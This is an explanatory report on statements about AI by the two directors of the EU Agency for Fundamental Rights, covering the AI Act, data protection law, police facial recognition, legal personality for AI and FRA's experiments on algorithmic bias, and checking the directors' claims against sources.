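# What the Directors of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights Have Said About AI

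## The agency, its two directors and the laws they refer to

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), based in Vienna, researches how well the EU and its member states respect human rights, which EU law calls fundamental rights, and advises them on how to do better. Its directors have spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2019. Michael O'Flaherty led the agency while the EU was negotiating its AI law, the AI Act. Sirpa Rautio took over a few months before the EU adopted the Act and has spent much of her time on how to apply it.

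### What FRA can and cannot do

FRA opened on 1 March 2007. It replaced the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia, which had worked in Vienna since 1997, and its remit was extended to the full range of rights in EU law. The EU's treaties did not expressly provide for such an agency, so the member states' governments had to agree on it unanimously under a clause for such cases. Some of those involved did not want a strong agency. Molnár (2026) writes in *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* that the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, worried most about duplication. Molnár is a senior legal researcher at FRA who writes in a personal capacity, so the account is well informed but comes from an insider.

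Under its founding regulation, which the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/555* (2022) amended, the agency provides "assistance and expertise relating to fundamental rights" to the EU's institutions and agencies, and to member states when they implement EU law. Its remit does not cover foreign and security policy.

FRA draws on social science as much as law to gather evidence. It runs large surveys, such as an EU-wide one on violence against women in 2014, and pays a contractor in every member state to report on national law and practice. Staff combine this material with legal analysis, and a committee of 11 independent experts advises on the methods. The agency uses the results to produce comparative reports, legal opinions and training for officials. Molnár cites its 2022 report on bias in algorithms as a good example of this approach. The agency is small, with about 110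 staff and a budget of about €26.6 million in 2025, and Molnár ranks it among the less well-funded of the EU's justice and home affairs agencies.

If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person cannot take the case to FRA. The agency does not decide complaints, and it cannot fine a company or a government or veto a law. It also may not address whether an existing EU act is lawful or whether a particular member state has broken EU law. The EU's Court of Justice decides the first question, and the European Commission pursues the second.

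FRA may also publish formal conclusions, opinions and reports on a Commission proposal, or on the positions that the institutions take while negotiating it, only if the institution concerned asks. According to Molnár, most requests come from the European Parliament, few come from the Commission, and the Council of the EU, where national governments are represented, has never made one. So once the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, FRA could not issue an official opinion on the bill on its own initiative. It could still research AI in general, and its director could still give talks. The restriction covers conclusions, opinions and reports but does not mention speeches, so a director can probably comment on a bill more freely in a speech than the agency can in its publications.

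A director's statements about AI are advice that no ministry, company or court is legally bound to follow. Any effect the advice has depends on politicians, officials or judges finding it useful. Some of the scholars Molnár cites have a deeper worry that an agency confined to expert advice will tend to present political conflicts over rights as technical problems.

### Michael O'Flaherty and Sirpa Rautio

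The Commission shortlists candidates for director, the Parliament and the Council interview and rank them, and FRA's Management Board chooses one. The Board consists mainly of one independent expert from each member state. The director's term is five years, and the Board can extend it once. Directors work independently, and the Board can dismiss one early only for misconduct, poor performance or serious irregularities. Renewal is more delicate because it requires a proposal from the Commission, which also drafts the laws a director may want to comment on.

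O'Flaherty is an Irish human rights lawyer. When the Board chose him in September 2015, he was a professor at the National University of Ireland, Galway, and director of the Irish Centre for Human Rights, according to FRA's announcement. He had also been Chief Commissioner of the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission and, from 2004 to 2012, a member of the United Nations Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, according to a conference biography from Justice with Children. He took office on 16 December 2015. His term ended on 15 December 2023 (FRA, 2023), so he was still director when he made his remarks of 26 September 2023. The Council of Europe then elected him its Commissioner for Human Rights, as Agence Europe's *Irishman Michael O’Flaherty to be Council of Europe’s new Commissioner* reported, and he took up that post on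 1 April 2024.

Rautio is a Finnish lawyer who became director on 1 March 2024. Her official FRA CV lists some 20 years abroad with the World Bank, the United Nations, the Council of Europe, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. She then set up the Finnish Human Rights Centre, part of Finland's national human rights institution, and ran it from March 2012 to February 2024. From 2022 she also chaired the European network of such institutions. She sat on FRA's Management Board, which sets the agency's priorities and adopts its budget, from 2015 to 2020. She chaired the board from July 2017, for much of O'Flaherty's time as director.

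### The Charter, the Convention and the data protection regulation

Both directors refer constantly to a handful of legal texts, and these do not bind the same people.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union became binding in December 2009. Its rights include human dignity, private life, protection of personal data, non-discrimination and an effective remedy before a court. It binds the EU's institutions in everything they do, but the member states only when they implement EU law. It will usually apply to a police force that uses facial recognition, because EU law regulates how police handle personal data. Most Charter rights can be limited, but a limit needs a basis in law, must leave the essence of the right intact, and must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Charter's text does not address private companies. It affects them mostly through EU laws that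 put its rights into practice, although the Court of Justice has let people rely on a few of those rights, including non-discrimination, directly against a private employer.

The European Convention on Human Rights is a 1950 Council of Europe treaty that binds the organisation's member states, including all 27 EU countries, whether or not EU law is involved. A person who has exhausted the national courts can bring a case against the state before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Nobody can sue a company there, but a state may breach the Convention by failing to protect people from what a company does.

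The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, directly binds public and private organisations that process personal data, including firms outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. National data protection authorities enforce it with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Police work comes under a separate directive, and the GDPR does not cover systems that use no personal data.

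The words "artificial intelligence" appear in none of these three texts. O'Flaherty's central argument was that they govern it all the same.

### The AI Act

The AI Act was the first EU law to deal with AI as such. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, the Parliament and the Council adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It binds mainly providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use one in their work. Both can be public bodies or private firms. What they have to do depends on the risk:

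| Category | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; since 2 December 2026, systems for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | Ban |
| High-risk AI systems | Systems used in recruitment, welfare, policing, border control or the courts; safety components of certain products | Permitted, with duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight |
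| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or with artificial content |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost no new duties |

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses that matter most for fundamental rights. A system on that list can still be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, and the provider makes the initial judgement.

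The duties start in stages. The first bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), or AI Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

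Article 27, the provision closest to FRA's concerns, requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk AI system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private company that doesn't provide public services therefore doesn't have to carry out the assessment when it screens job applicants with AI, even though recruitment is a high-risk use.

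The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harm they may suffer. The assessment must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in that country. Article 27 does not require the deployer to get that authority's approval before using the system. Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer that has already covered some of these points in a data protection impact assessment can refer to that assessment or copy in the relevant parts. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, must supply a template questionnaire.

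Article 77 lets national authorities that supervise or enforce fundamental rights under EU law, such as equality bodies, obtain information about AI systems when they need it for their existing work. It does not create a new regulator. The Austrian government explains in Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* that an authority qualifies as an Article 77 body only if national legislation has already given it powers of supervision or enforcement.

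The original wording, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 77*, let such a body request any documentation that the Act requires for the high-risk uses in Annex III. The body only had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. Under the 2026 wording, the body sends its request to that authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, get the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay. The two must also cooperate and assist each other. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone has infringed fundamental rights, the Article 77 body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

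FRA is not an Article 77 body, since it is not a national authority and does not enforce laws. The AI Act does give it a permanent seat on an advisory forum that provides expertise to the Commission and the board of member states' representatives. It has also signed a memorandum with two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to cooperate on AI standards, which is about as close as it comes to writing technical rules.

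The Council of Europe has its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. It obliges the states that ratify it to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, but leaves them more choice about how to deal with private companies.

### Dated statements by the two directors

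The directors' statements on AI include the following:

- December 2020: O'Flaherty's foreword to FRA's report *Getting the future right*, for EU and national policymakers.
- December 2022: O'Flaherty's foreword to FRA's report *Bias in algorithms*, for the same readers, who were by then negotiating the AI Act.
- 26 September 2023: O'Flaherty's remarks as director, less than three months before his term ended and with the AI Act still under negotiation.
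- December 2025: Rautio's foreword to FRA's report *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, for the EU institutions and the national authorities that have to apply the AI Act.

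## O'Flaherty's argument that human rights law already governs AI

O'Flaherty took about two years to develop the full argument. In *Video blog by Michael O'Flaherty* (December 2019), he admitted that he didn't know what kind of regulation AI needed, but he was sure it needed a rulebook based on human rights law and "not primarily on ethics". He wanted the commitments states had made in treaties to hold online too.

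O'Flaherty gave his reasoning a year later, at an online conference that FRA ran on 14 December 2020 with the German government, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU. In his opening speech, *Doing AI the European way* (2020), he named three assumptions behind the agency's research, which became the core of the argument. On 21 October 2021, he gave the speech *AI and the law* (2021) at a Vatican symposium on AI. His statement there that "we are not in a legal terra nullius" (Latin for land that belongs to nobody) sums up his position.

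Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. People make AI, feed it with data and run it.
2. Human rights law governs what people do, whatever tools they use, so it applies online as it does offline.
3. The duty to protect those rights falls on the state, even where private companies build the systems.
4. Some existing law already constrains AI in detail, above all the GDPR.
5. AI still raises some new problems, and these need new law.

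O'Flaherty's claim that people make AI matters because it rules out the excuse that nobody controls a system and so nobody has to answer for it. His view implies that people chose the data, bought the system and acted on its output, so a court has someone to hold responsible. That person may not be able to explain what the system did. In his foreword to FRA's *Getting the future right* (2020), the study behind the conference, O'Flaherty acknowledged that neither the users of AI nor its regulators always fully understand it.

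Courts had already begun to apply rights law to algorithms. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to flag possible benefit fraud. Without needing an AI law, the court found that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

Although O'Flaherty argued that human rights law already governs AI, he told the Vatican audience that additional rules and treaties were obviously necessary and that parts of the industry were still resisting regulation. An official assessment in Estonia, which FRA cites, concluded instead that existing law was sufficient and that the country would not need a separate AI law in the foreseeable future.

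### What FRA learned from people who use AI

FRA's researchers interviewed 91 public officials and company staff, along with ten experts from regulators, campaign groups and the legal profession. The researchers asked what people used AI for, which rights they thought it affected and how they checked for harm. The examples came from Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain, and mostly concerned social benefits, predictive policing, health care and targeted advertising.

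Everyone knew about data protection. Most also accepted that AI could, in principle, discriminate, but they rarely raised the subject themselves, and few thought their own system might do it. A common mistake was to believe that a system can't discriminate if nobody gives it data on sex, age or ethnic origin. Other data can stand in for these. A postcode, for example, can be a strong indication of someone's ethnic origin.

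Interviewees knew little about other rights, such as dignity or a fair trial, though public officials knew more than companies did. None of those working in targeted advertising believed their systems harmed anyone's rights. An interviewee at one Spanish company could not see why human rights were relevant once the company had taken care of data protection. Organisations did carry out checks before using AI, but mostly on technical matters.

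O'Flaherty simplified FRA's findings in his speech. He said there was a sense in the private sector that "the only human right engaged is privacy", but FRA reported that practically all interviewees were also aware of non-discrimination. His remark that companies were naive about the neutrality of technology fits the findings better.

About a hundred interviews can't show how common these attitudes were across the EU. The interviewees were also talking to a human rights agency, which probably made them sound more aware of rights than they were. Even so, many of the people who had to apply rights law to AI knew only a small part of it. FRA also cites an EU opinion poll in which only 40% of Europeans knew they could have a say when a machine makes a decision about them.

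### Whether existing law is enough

Training can fix ignorance of the law, but it can't fix gaps in the law itself.

One gap is that an intelligence service using AI for national security may not be implementing EU law, so it can fall outside both the Charter and the GDPR.

The Convention still applies there, and it also reaches companies indirectly, through the state's duty to protect people from them, known as a positive obligation. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a private company monitored an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him in 2007. He brought a case against Romania for failing to protect his privacy and won in 2017, because the Romanian courts had not properly weighed his privacy against his employer's interests.

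The same reasoning would cover an employer who monitors staff with AI, so O'Flaherty is right that the state's duty extends to private systems. But the engineer waited ten years for his judgment and received no damages. States also have a lot of freedom in how they meet the duty, and a company can't work out from the duty how to test a hiring algorithm. FRA points companies to the United Nations' non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which every business should look for and prevent harm to people's rights.

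The GDPR, which binds companies directly, is the best evidence for O'Flaherty's case. But a developer who trains a system on properly anonymised data may fall outside it. Its restriction on automated decisions applies only to those based "solely" on automated processing, which left it unclear whether a decision counts if an official approves everything the software recommends. FRA thought that such a decision was in effect automated, and that a real reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Interviewees in public administration stressed that humans reviewed their systems' results, but rarely described what the review involved. The Court of Justice cleared up part of the uncertainty in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

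O'Flaherty often mentioned the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which is a good test of his argument. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay large sums, and its risk-scoring software had used nationality as a factor. Human rights and data protection law applied throughout. These laws allowed the Dutch data protection authority to fine the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, but they had not prevented the harm.

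Existing law applies to AI but isn't enough, and O'Flaherty never claimed it was. In FRA's 2020 press release for the study, *Now is the time to ensure artificial intelligence works for Europeans*, he said that the EU "needs to clarify how existing rules apply to AI". He was blunter in a Dublin speech of 26 September 2023, *Protecting Human Rights in the Digital Age*, where he admitted that human rights specialists had been great on the rhetoric but had failed to show concretely how their standards apply to AI. His demands for testing, oversight, remedies and transparency were an attempt to show this.

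New EU law also helps by widening the Charter's reach. When a member state applies the AI Act, it is implementing EU law, so the Charter binds it.

### Why he prefers rights to ethics

When O'Flaherty recorded his video blog, an expert group set up by the Commission had already published ethics guidelines for AI, in April 2019, and many companies had written their own. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, a paper for a German think tank, Saslow and Lorenz (2019) objected that such principles were unclear and unenforceable, and were often proposed by the technology companies themselves. They argued that human rights law, by contrast, had been used for decades and imposed obligations.

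O'Flaherty made a similar case in Dublin. He called ethics "an inherently subjective area", in which people can differ about what is good. They can therefore bend ethical language towards the outcome they want, and he thought this helped to explain why ethics had dominated the debate. He saw human rights as a firmer basis because states had negotiated the texts, and courts and monitoring bodies uphold them.

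Defenders of ethics have good replies. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who sat on the Commission's expert group, has argued for what he calls soft ethics, which concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with the law. An insurer, for instance, may be legally free to use its customers' data in ways it would do better to avoid, and rights law can't help much with that choice.

Rights law also depends on moral judgement. Nobody can tell from the word "proportionate" how many innocent people the police may stop to catch one suspect. An interviewee at an Estonian company told FRA that the GDPR offers principles, "but it comes down to ethical issues and interpretation". O'Flaherty himself said in Dublin that human rights are rarely absolute and that states can limit them for the public good. The expert group had based its ethical principles on fundamental rights, so the two approaches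 were less opposed than he made them sound.

His argument is therefore weak as a claim that ethics is subjective and rights are not, but much stronger as a claim about who settles disagreements. A company can write its own code of ethics, interpret it and excuse its own breaches. If someone takes the company to court over the GDPR, an independent judge decides the case, gives reasons and can order a remedy.

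O'Flaherty became more conciliatory over time. He ended his Vatican speech by saying that human rights specialists could work closely with ethicists, philosophers and theologians, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights starts from human dignity, though the setting may partly explain his tone. In Dublin he said of ethics and human rights that "it is not a competition", but he still wanted human rights at the centre.

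### Why he opposes legal personality for AI

The Vatican organisers had asked O'Flaherty to talk about legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. He accepted that the law could do this, as it had for corporations, but he thought it was a very bad idea.

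He suspected that people who liked the idea were treating machines as human. He said he had once spent about an hour on a hotel veranda watching a robot lawnmower, and had felt sorry for it and wanted to pet it.

For the legal argument he relied on Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore. His summary matches Chesterman's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), which goes through the supposed benefits and finds that the law can achieve most of them by other means:

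- **Liability:** The gaps in existing law are often overstated. If a machine could be liable, companies would have an incentive to shift their risks onto it.
- **Contracts:** Trading algorithms already conclude binding deals on behalf of firms.
- **Copyright:** British law since 1988 has treated the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author of a computer-generated work.
- **Punishment:** The authorities can recall a dangerous product or revoke a licence. A fine would deter a machine only if its programming sought to maximise money.

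O'Flaherty was harsher than Chesterman, his source. He said that Chesterman considered the human likeness of machines a "preposterous" basis for legal personality, but Chesterman took the idea seriously, spent much of the article on it, and concluded only that the arguments so far were insufficient. O'Flaherty also warned that legal personality would be a short step from giving machines rights that compete with human ones. Chesterman noted that the law can give different persons very different rights, and suggested that people who assume an electronic person would get all the human ones may themselves be mistakenly treating machines as human.

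The worry about liability is more convincing. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), Chesterman describes a self-driving car with its own legal personality. Its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for any accident, and the victim would get nothing if the car owned nothing. He still thinks that every state should avoid giving AI this status for now, though he now adds that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every domain, may require rethinking this.

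### Facial recognition and the proportionality test

Police use of facial recognition is a practical example of how existing rights law applies to AI. FRA's *Facial recognition technology* (2019), published less than three weeks before the video blog, deals with live systems that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. O'Flaherty took the same approach in *Data protection in policing* (2021), a speech to police data protection specialists at a Europol conference on 18 October 2021. He said that the state can limit rights, but only if it strictly respects legality, necessity and proportionality, which it has to assess in each context.

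Suppose that a police force wants to scan faces at a railway station to find people on a watchlist.

The first test is legality, which requires a law that permits the scanning and is public and precise enough for people to foresee how the police will use it. FRA found no laws or guidance on whom the police could put on such a list, so a real deployment in 2019 might well have failed this test. The scanning must also leave the essence of each right intact. Scanning that destroys the core of the right to privacy, for example, is unlawful however useful it is.

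Next, the police have to show that the scanning is necessary. Preventing crime is a legitimate aim, but they must also consider whether they could achieve it less intrusively. Authorities told FRA that they aimed to find wanted people more efficiently and cut costs, and that their staff could not watch all the camera footage. Saving money seems a poor reason to scan everyone at a station.

Proportionality means weighing the benefit against the harm, and here the details of the system matter a great deal. The German authorities tested three facial recognition programs together at a Berlin station, using volunteers. They could count a match when any of the three programs reported one, or only when all three agreed:

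| | Any one program reports a match | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people missed | 8.8% | 31.9% |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 0.34% | 0.00018% |
| Wrong flags per day among 100,000 passers-by | About 340 | About 0.2 |

If ten wanted people walked through that station in a day, the looser setting would find about nine of them, and the police might stop 340 innocent people. The stricter setting would find about seven and wrongly flag someone about once every five days. The German authorities considered the looser setting's error rate unacceptable and the stricter one's very low. Which setting is proportionate depends on whom the police are looking for, because missing three terrorists in ten is more serious than missing three pickpockets in ten.

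These results date from 2018, and the software has improved since. But FRA thought serious problems would remain even if the software never made a mistake. People might avoid public places or stay away from protests if they knew the police could identify them. The agency found it difficult to imagine that scanning demonstrators could ever be necessary and proportionate. It concluded that police use of live facial recognition should remain exceptional, limited to fighting terrorism and other serious crime or finding missing people and victims.

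O'Flaherty supported his call for caution with a 2019 FRA survey in which 17% of people in the EU were willing to share facial images with the state for identity purposes. That is weak evidence of what people think about police cameras. The 2019 paper cites a British survey in which only 9% felt completely uncomfortable with the police using facial recognition.

Other official bodies wanted to go much further. In *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on automated recognition of faces and other human features in publicly accessible spaces. In September 2021 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights called for a moratorium on such systems, according to Biometric Update's *Public facial recognition so far penned in by trust issues*. When O'Flaherty spoke to the police a month later, he did not call for a ban or a moratorium.

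The disagreement is mostly about whether facial recognition violates the essence of the right. Computer Weekly reported that the heads of the two data protection bodies argued that live facial recognition interferes with rights so severely that it may call their essence into question. If they were right, no competing interest could justify using it. FRA accepted that some forms of facial recognition go that far, but thought the police could justify others.

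There is also a practical case for a ban. A case-by-case test only works if someone carries it out honestly before switching on the cameras, and people who don't know the police have scanned them can't complain. But a complete ban would stop the police from using the technology to look for an abducted child.

The Commission's position ended up closer to FRA's. In January 2020 it dropped the idea of a temporary ban of up to five years. According to the document Biometric Update quoted at the time, the assessment would depend on the technology's purpose and on "the safeguards in place to protect individuals", which is almost word for word what FRA had written two months earlier. The final AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims and missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and other serious threats to life, or locate suspects in serious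 crimes. These exceptions are close to the list in FRA's 2019 paper.

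## What O'Flaherty wanted the new AI laws to contain

O'Flaherty thought existing law applied to AI, but he also wanted new rules. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, he described at length what those rules should contain in FRA's *Automating Human Rights?*, an interview with a Forbes journalist at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2022. His Dublin speech of September 2023 went further and addressed the people drafting the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty.

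### Four lists of seven points

O'Flaherty gave his first list, of seven points, in December 2020, as conclusions from FRA's interviews with people who use AI. He gave two more lists to the Europol conference and the Vatican symposium, three days apart in October 2021, and a fourth in Dublin.

| | December 2020 | 18 October 2021 | 21 October 2021 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to all rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
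| Oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remedies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment or testing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A role for civil society | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other points | Industry values efficiency most; it knows little about rights | Strict conditions for limiting rights; digital literacy | Existing law applies; parts of industry resist regulation | A broad definition of AI; an answer to the innovation objection |

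O'Flaherty wanted the law to address all rights, not only privacy. His example in Lisbon was police facial recognition, which can also restrict people's freedom of movement and association.

### Definition, testing, remedies and transparency

The definition of AI determines which systems the law covers. O'Flaherty warned in Dublin that an overly sophisticated definition could leave out the databases that authorities use at Europe's borders, because these are "very basic AI". Simple systems can still do serious harm, and he mentioned migration databases that record a child as an adult. A broad definition will cover a lot of harmless software, but that matters less under a law like the AI Act, which puts almost no new duties on low-risk systems.

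He wanted every high-risk system tested for its effects on human rights in the setting where people will use it. A company that tests a general-purpose system only "on the day it leaves the factory" can't know what its customers will do with it. A text classifier that misreads a word does little harm when it is sorting customer emails, but the same mistake can silence someone when a social network uses the classifier to delete posts. He also wanted developers and users to repeat the tests, because a system that learns from its own results can get worse.

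O'Flaherty told the Vatican audience that a right without a remedy is "an empty right". People can't seek a remedy if they don't know that a machine played a part in the decision, and in Lisbon he took the lack of complaints as a sign that most of them don't know. He did not mind whether the remedy was in the AI law itself or in a separate one. In September 2022, the Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

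O'Flaherty's demand for transparency became more modest. In 2021 he wanted full transparency of algorithms and training data. Later, in FRA's Lisbon interview, he said that "the whole world doesn't have to know" as long as the regulator does, and that scientists and regulators should work out the minimum a company must disclose. In Dublin he responded to the excuse that nobody understands how a system reaches its results by saying that its designers can still describe what they did, how they tested it and what data they used. He also rejected secrecy as an excuse, since judges already oversee national security services without revealing their secrets.

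The later version is more realistic and gives a regulator a lot of useful information. It is less helpful to someone whose loan application a system has rejected, because a description of the training data won't explain the rejection.

### Who should enforce the rules

In 2020 O'Flaherty wanted to give more power to existing bodies. He named data protection authorities, equality bodies and national human rights institutions, and thought they should carry out risk assessments or at least monitor them. These bodies already know rights law, though few employ many engineers.

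At the Europol conference in 2021, O'Flaherty called for independent oversight of high-risk technology. He said FRA had found considerable openness to this. The harder problem, he said, was the overseers' mandate, which had to extend beyond privacy. He added that overseers needed enough money and training. Three days later, at the Vatican, he asked for an authority independent of both the state and industry. He accepted that no authority could look at every AI system, so companies would have to regulate themselves to some extent.

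He did not explain who would appoint or pay an authority independent of the state. Equality bodies and data protection authorities are publicly funded, so he probably meant legal independence from the government of the day. If so, the 2021 proposal is compatible with the 2020 one.

In Dublin he talked mostly about staff. He said overseers needed human rights specialists, "not just privacy people", and he suspected that those designing the system hadn't realised how much work it would involve. He still wanted national human rights institutions to take part, but now in a dialogue about the rules, a much smaller role than carrying out risk assessments.

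### FRA's experiments with algorithms

O'Flaherty's best evidence for repeated testing is in FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022). FRA built one set of algorithms to predict crime and another to detect offensive speech, and tested both for bias.

FRA's crime experiment simulated a feedback loop in an imaginary city with artificial data. Police detect more crime where they patrol, so their records show more crime there, and software that learns from those records sends even more patrols there. FRA assumed that the police record only a third of all crimes and that a patrol makes them five times as likely to detect one.

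In one simulation, two districts had the same amount of crime, but 80% of the patrols started out in one of them. A simple rule that sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept the split at 80 to 20. A basic machine learning algorithm sent every patrol to the district that had started with more within about 40 weeks. When the patrols started out evenly divided, the algorithm still ended up sending them all to one district. In five of ten runs this was the first district and in the other five it was the second, purely by chance. The shift took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

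A regulator who tested that software at launch would have found nothing wrong with where it sent the police. In FRA's press release for the study, O'Flaherty therefore called for a system to assess bias "before and while using algorithms".

But the simulation left out people, and FRA acknowledged that real officers would question such predictions and that developers can add mathematical limits to stop a model from going to extremes. O'Flaherty mentioned none of this in Lisbon, where he said the loops were producing "massively mistaken information for the police services" and sending them to the wrong parts of the city, which sounds as if it had happened to a real police force.

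For the speech experiment, FRA trained nine filters on real social media posts, three each in English, German and Italian. It had to build its own because most companies' filters are proprietary and closed to outside testing, which supports O'Flaherty's case for transparency. FRA then tested the filters on thousands of invented sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. On average, the English filters flagged 60% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, 51% of those about gay people and 38% of those about Jews. They rated "I am Christian" 5% likely to be offensive and "I am Muslim" 72% likely.

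O'Flaherty's favourite example, which he used in both Lisbon and Dublin, was a filter that caught "I hate Jews" but let "I hate Jews love" through. FRA's report does not include that result, but it has a similar one, in which adding "Love" to "Kill all Europeans" cut the predicted probability of offence from 73% to 45%. In an Italian filter, however, adding another "love" after "Love all Jews" made almost no difference. His example is plausible, but adding "love" didn't always work, and it probably works less well on newer language models, which are much better at taking context into account.

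In Dublin he also wrongly used the example to show how feedback loops multiply errors. The filters gave too much weight to single words, but they did not learn from their own decisions. He was also wrong to say that FRA had found moderation largely ineffective in "lesser-used languages". Besides English, FRA tested only German and Italian. The filters for those languages were considerably worse than the English ones, but most still classified at least three-quarters of real posts correctly.

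The invented sentences were harder for the English filters, which classified 70% to 76% of them correctly, compared with 93% to 94% of real posts. The experiments are good evidence that such errors can happen and that a quick check may miss them, but they can't show how often the errors happen on real platforms or in real police forces.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal was O'Flaherty's main example of real harm, but he gave different figures for how many people it affected. In his foreword to *Bias in Algorithms* he wrote of "hundreds of innocent families", and in Dublin he said thousands. The report itself gives a figure of around 26,000 parents.

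The core of his account is right. Many parents had an immigrant background, the Dutch data protection authority found the data processing discriminatory, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Some details are doubtful. In Lisbon he said that feedback loops had made the algorithm "more and more racist as time went on". FRA's account doesn't mention a feedback loop, but Amnesty International described the risk model as self-learning in 2021, so there may have been one. He also said that the bias was "by no means deliberate", which is generous given that the tax authority had used nationality as a risk factor.

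He also blamed the algorithm for too much. It selected applications for officials to examine, and the officials decided what to do. Parents lost a whole year's benefit over small mistakes because of how the authority interpreted the law, and the country's highest administrative court backed this interpretation until 2019. Testing the software might well have exposed the use of nationality, but it would not have stopped the authority from ruining people over a missing receipt. The parents did formally have a remedy, since they could go to court, but for years the courts sided with the authority.

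### Two survey figures

O'Flaherty described the 17% in FRA's 2019 survey as "comfortable" sharing facial images with the state. But by his own account, FRA had asked how willing they were, which is different because many people who would rather not hand over a photo do so without much discomfort when they need a passport.

In Lisbon he said that FRA had asked Europeans in a large survey whether they would rather have facial recognition or a police officer check them at an airport, and that 90% trusted the machine more. The closest match is a survey of about 1,200 travellers from outside the EU, which FRA carried out at seven border crossings in 2015 for eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases. eu-LISA's *Smart Borders Pilot* (2015) calls it "small-scale". According to eu-LISA's *Smart Borders Pilot Final Report* (2015), 32.1% of respondents would choose a machine, 33.6% would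 choose a border guard, and 26.3% had no preference.

Unless he meant a different survey, he was wrong about how many people took part, who they were and what they said. He may have been thinking of another finding from the same project, that 89% of travellers who gave feedback were satisfied with the new technology, but that is a guess. The survey does support a weaker version of his point, since 60.4% of the travellers thought that machines could discriminate less than border guards and only 10.6% thought they could discriminate more.

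eu-LISA reports that 54.8% of the same travellers also had no problem with the police accessing their data. This doesn't refute the 17% figure, which came from a different group answering a different question.

### Whether such rules slow innovation

The Forbes journalist asked O'Flaherty how Europe could protect rights and still compete with the United States and China, where companies face fewer constraints. He said that more respect for rights makes technology more trustworthy, and that trustworthy technology is more attractive and will do better in the long run, so he refused to describe the two goals as a balance. In Dublin he challenged his critics to prove that regulation stifles innovation. He also welcomed regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under a regulator's supervision, as long as nobody used them to bargain over rights.

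Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend a similar view. They point to aviation, where the chance of a fatal accident on a flight was 1 in 25,000 in the United States or Canada in 1959, and has recently been about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU. They also cite the strict American drug rules that followed the thalidomide disaster, in which more than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities. For AI, they argue that sandboxes give companies legal certainty and protect them from fines as long as they follow the agreed plan.

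These examples suggest that regulation can make products safer and so easier to trust, but they do not show that it produces more innovation. Eguiluz and colleagues define innovation as responsible innovation, which makes their conclusion partly true by definition. They also confuse two Dutch cases when they write that the court ruling on SyRI led to the government's resignation. The government resigned over the childcare benefits case.

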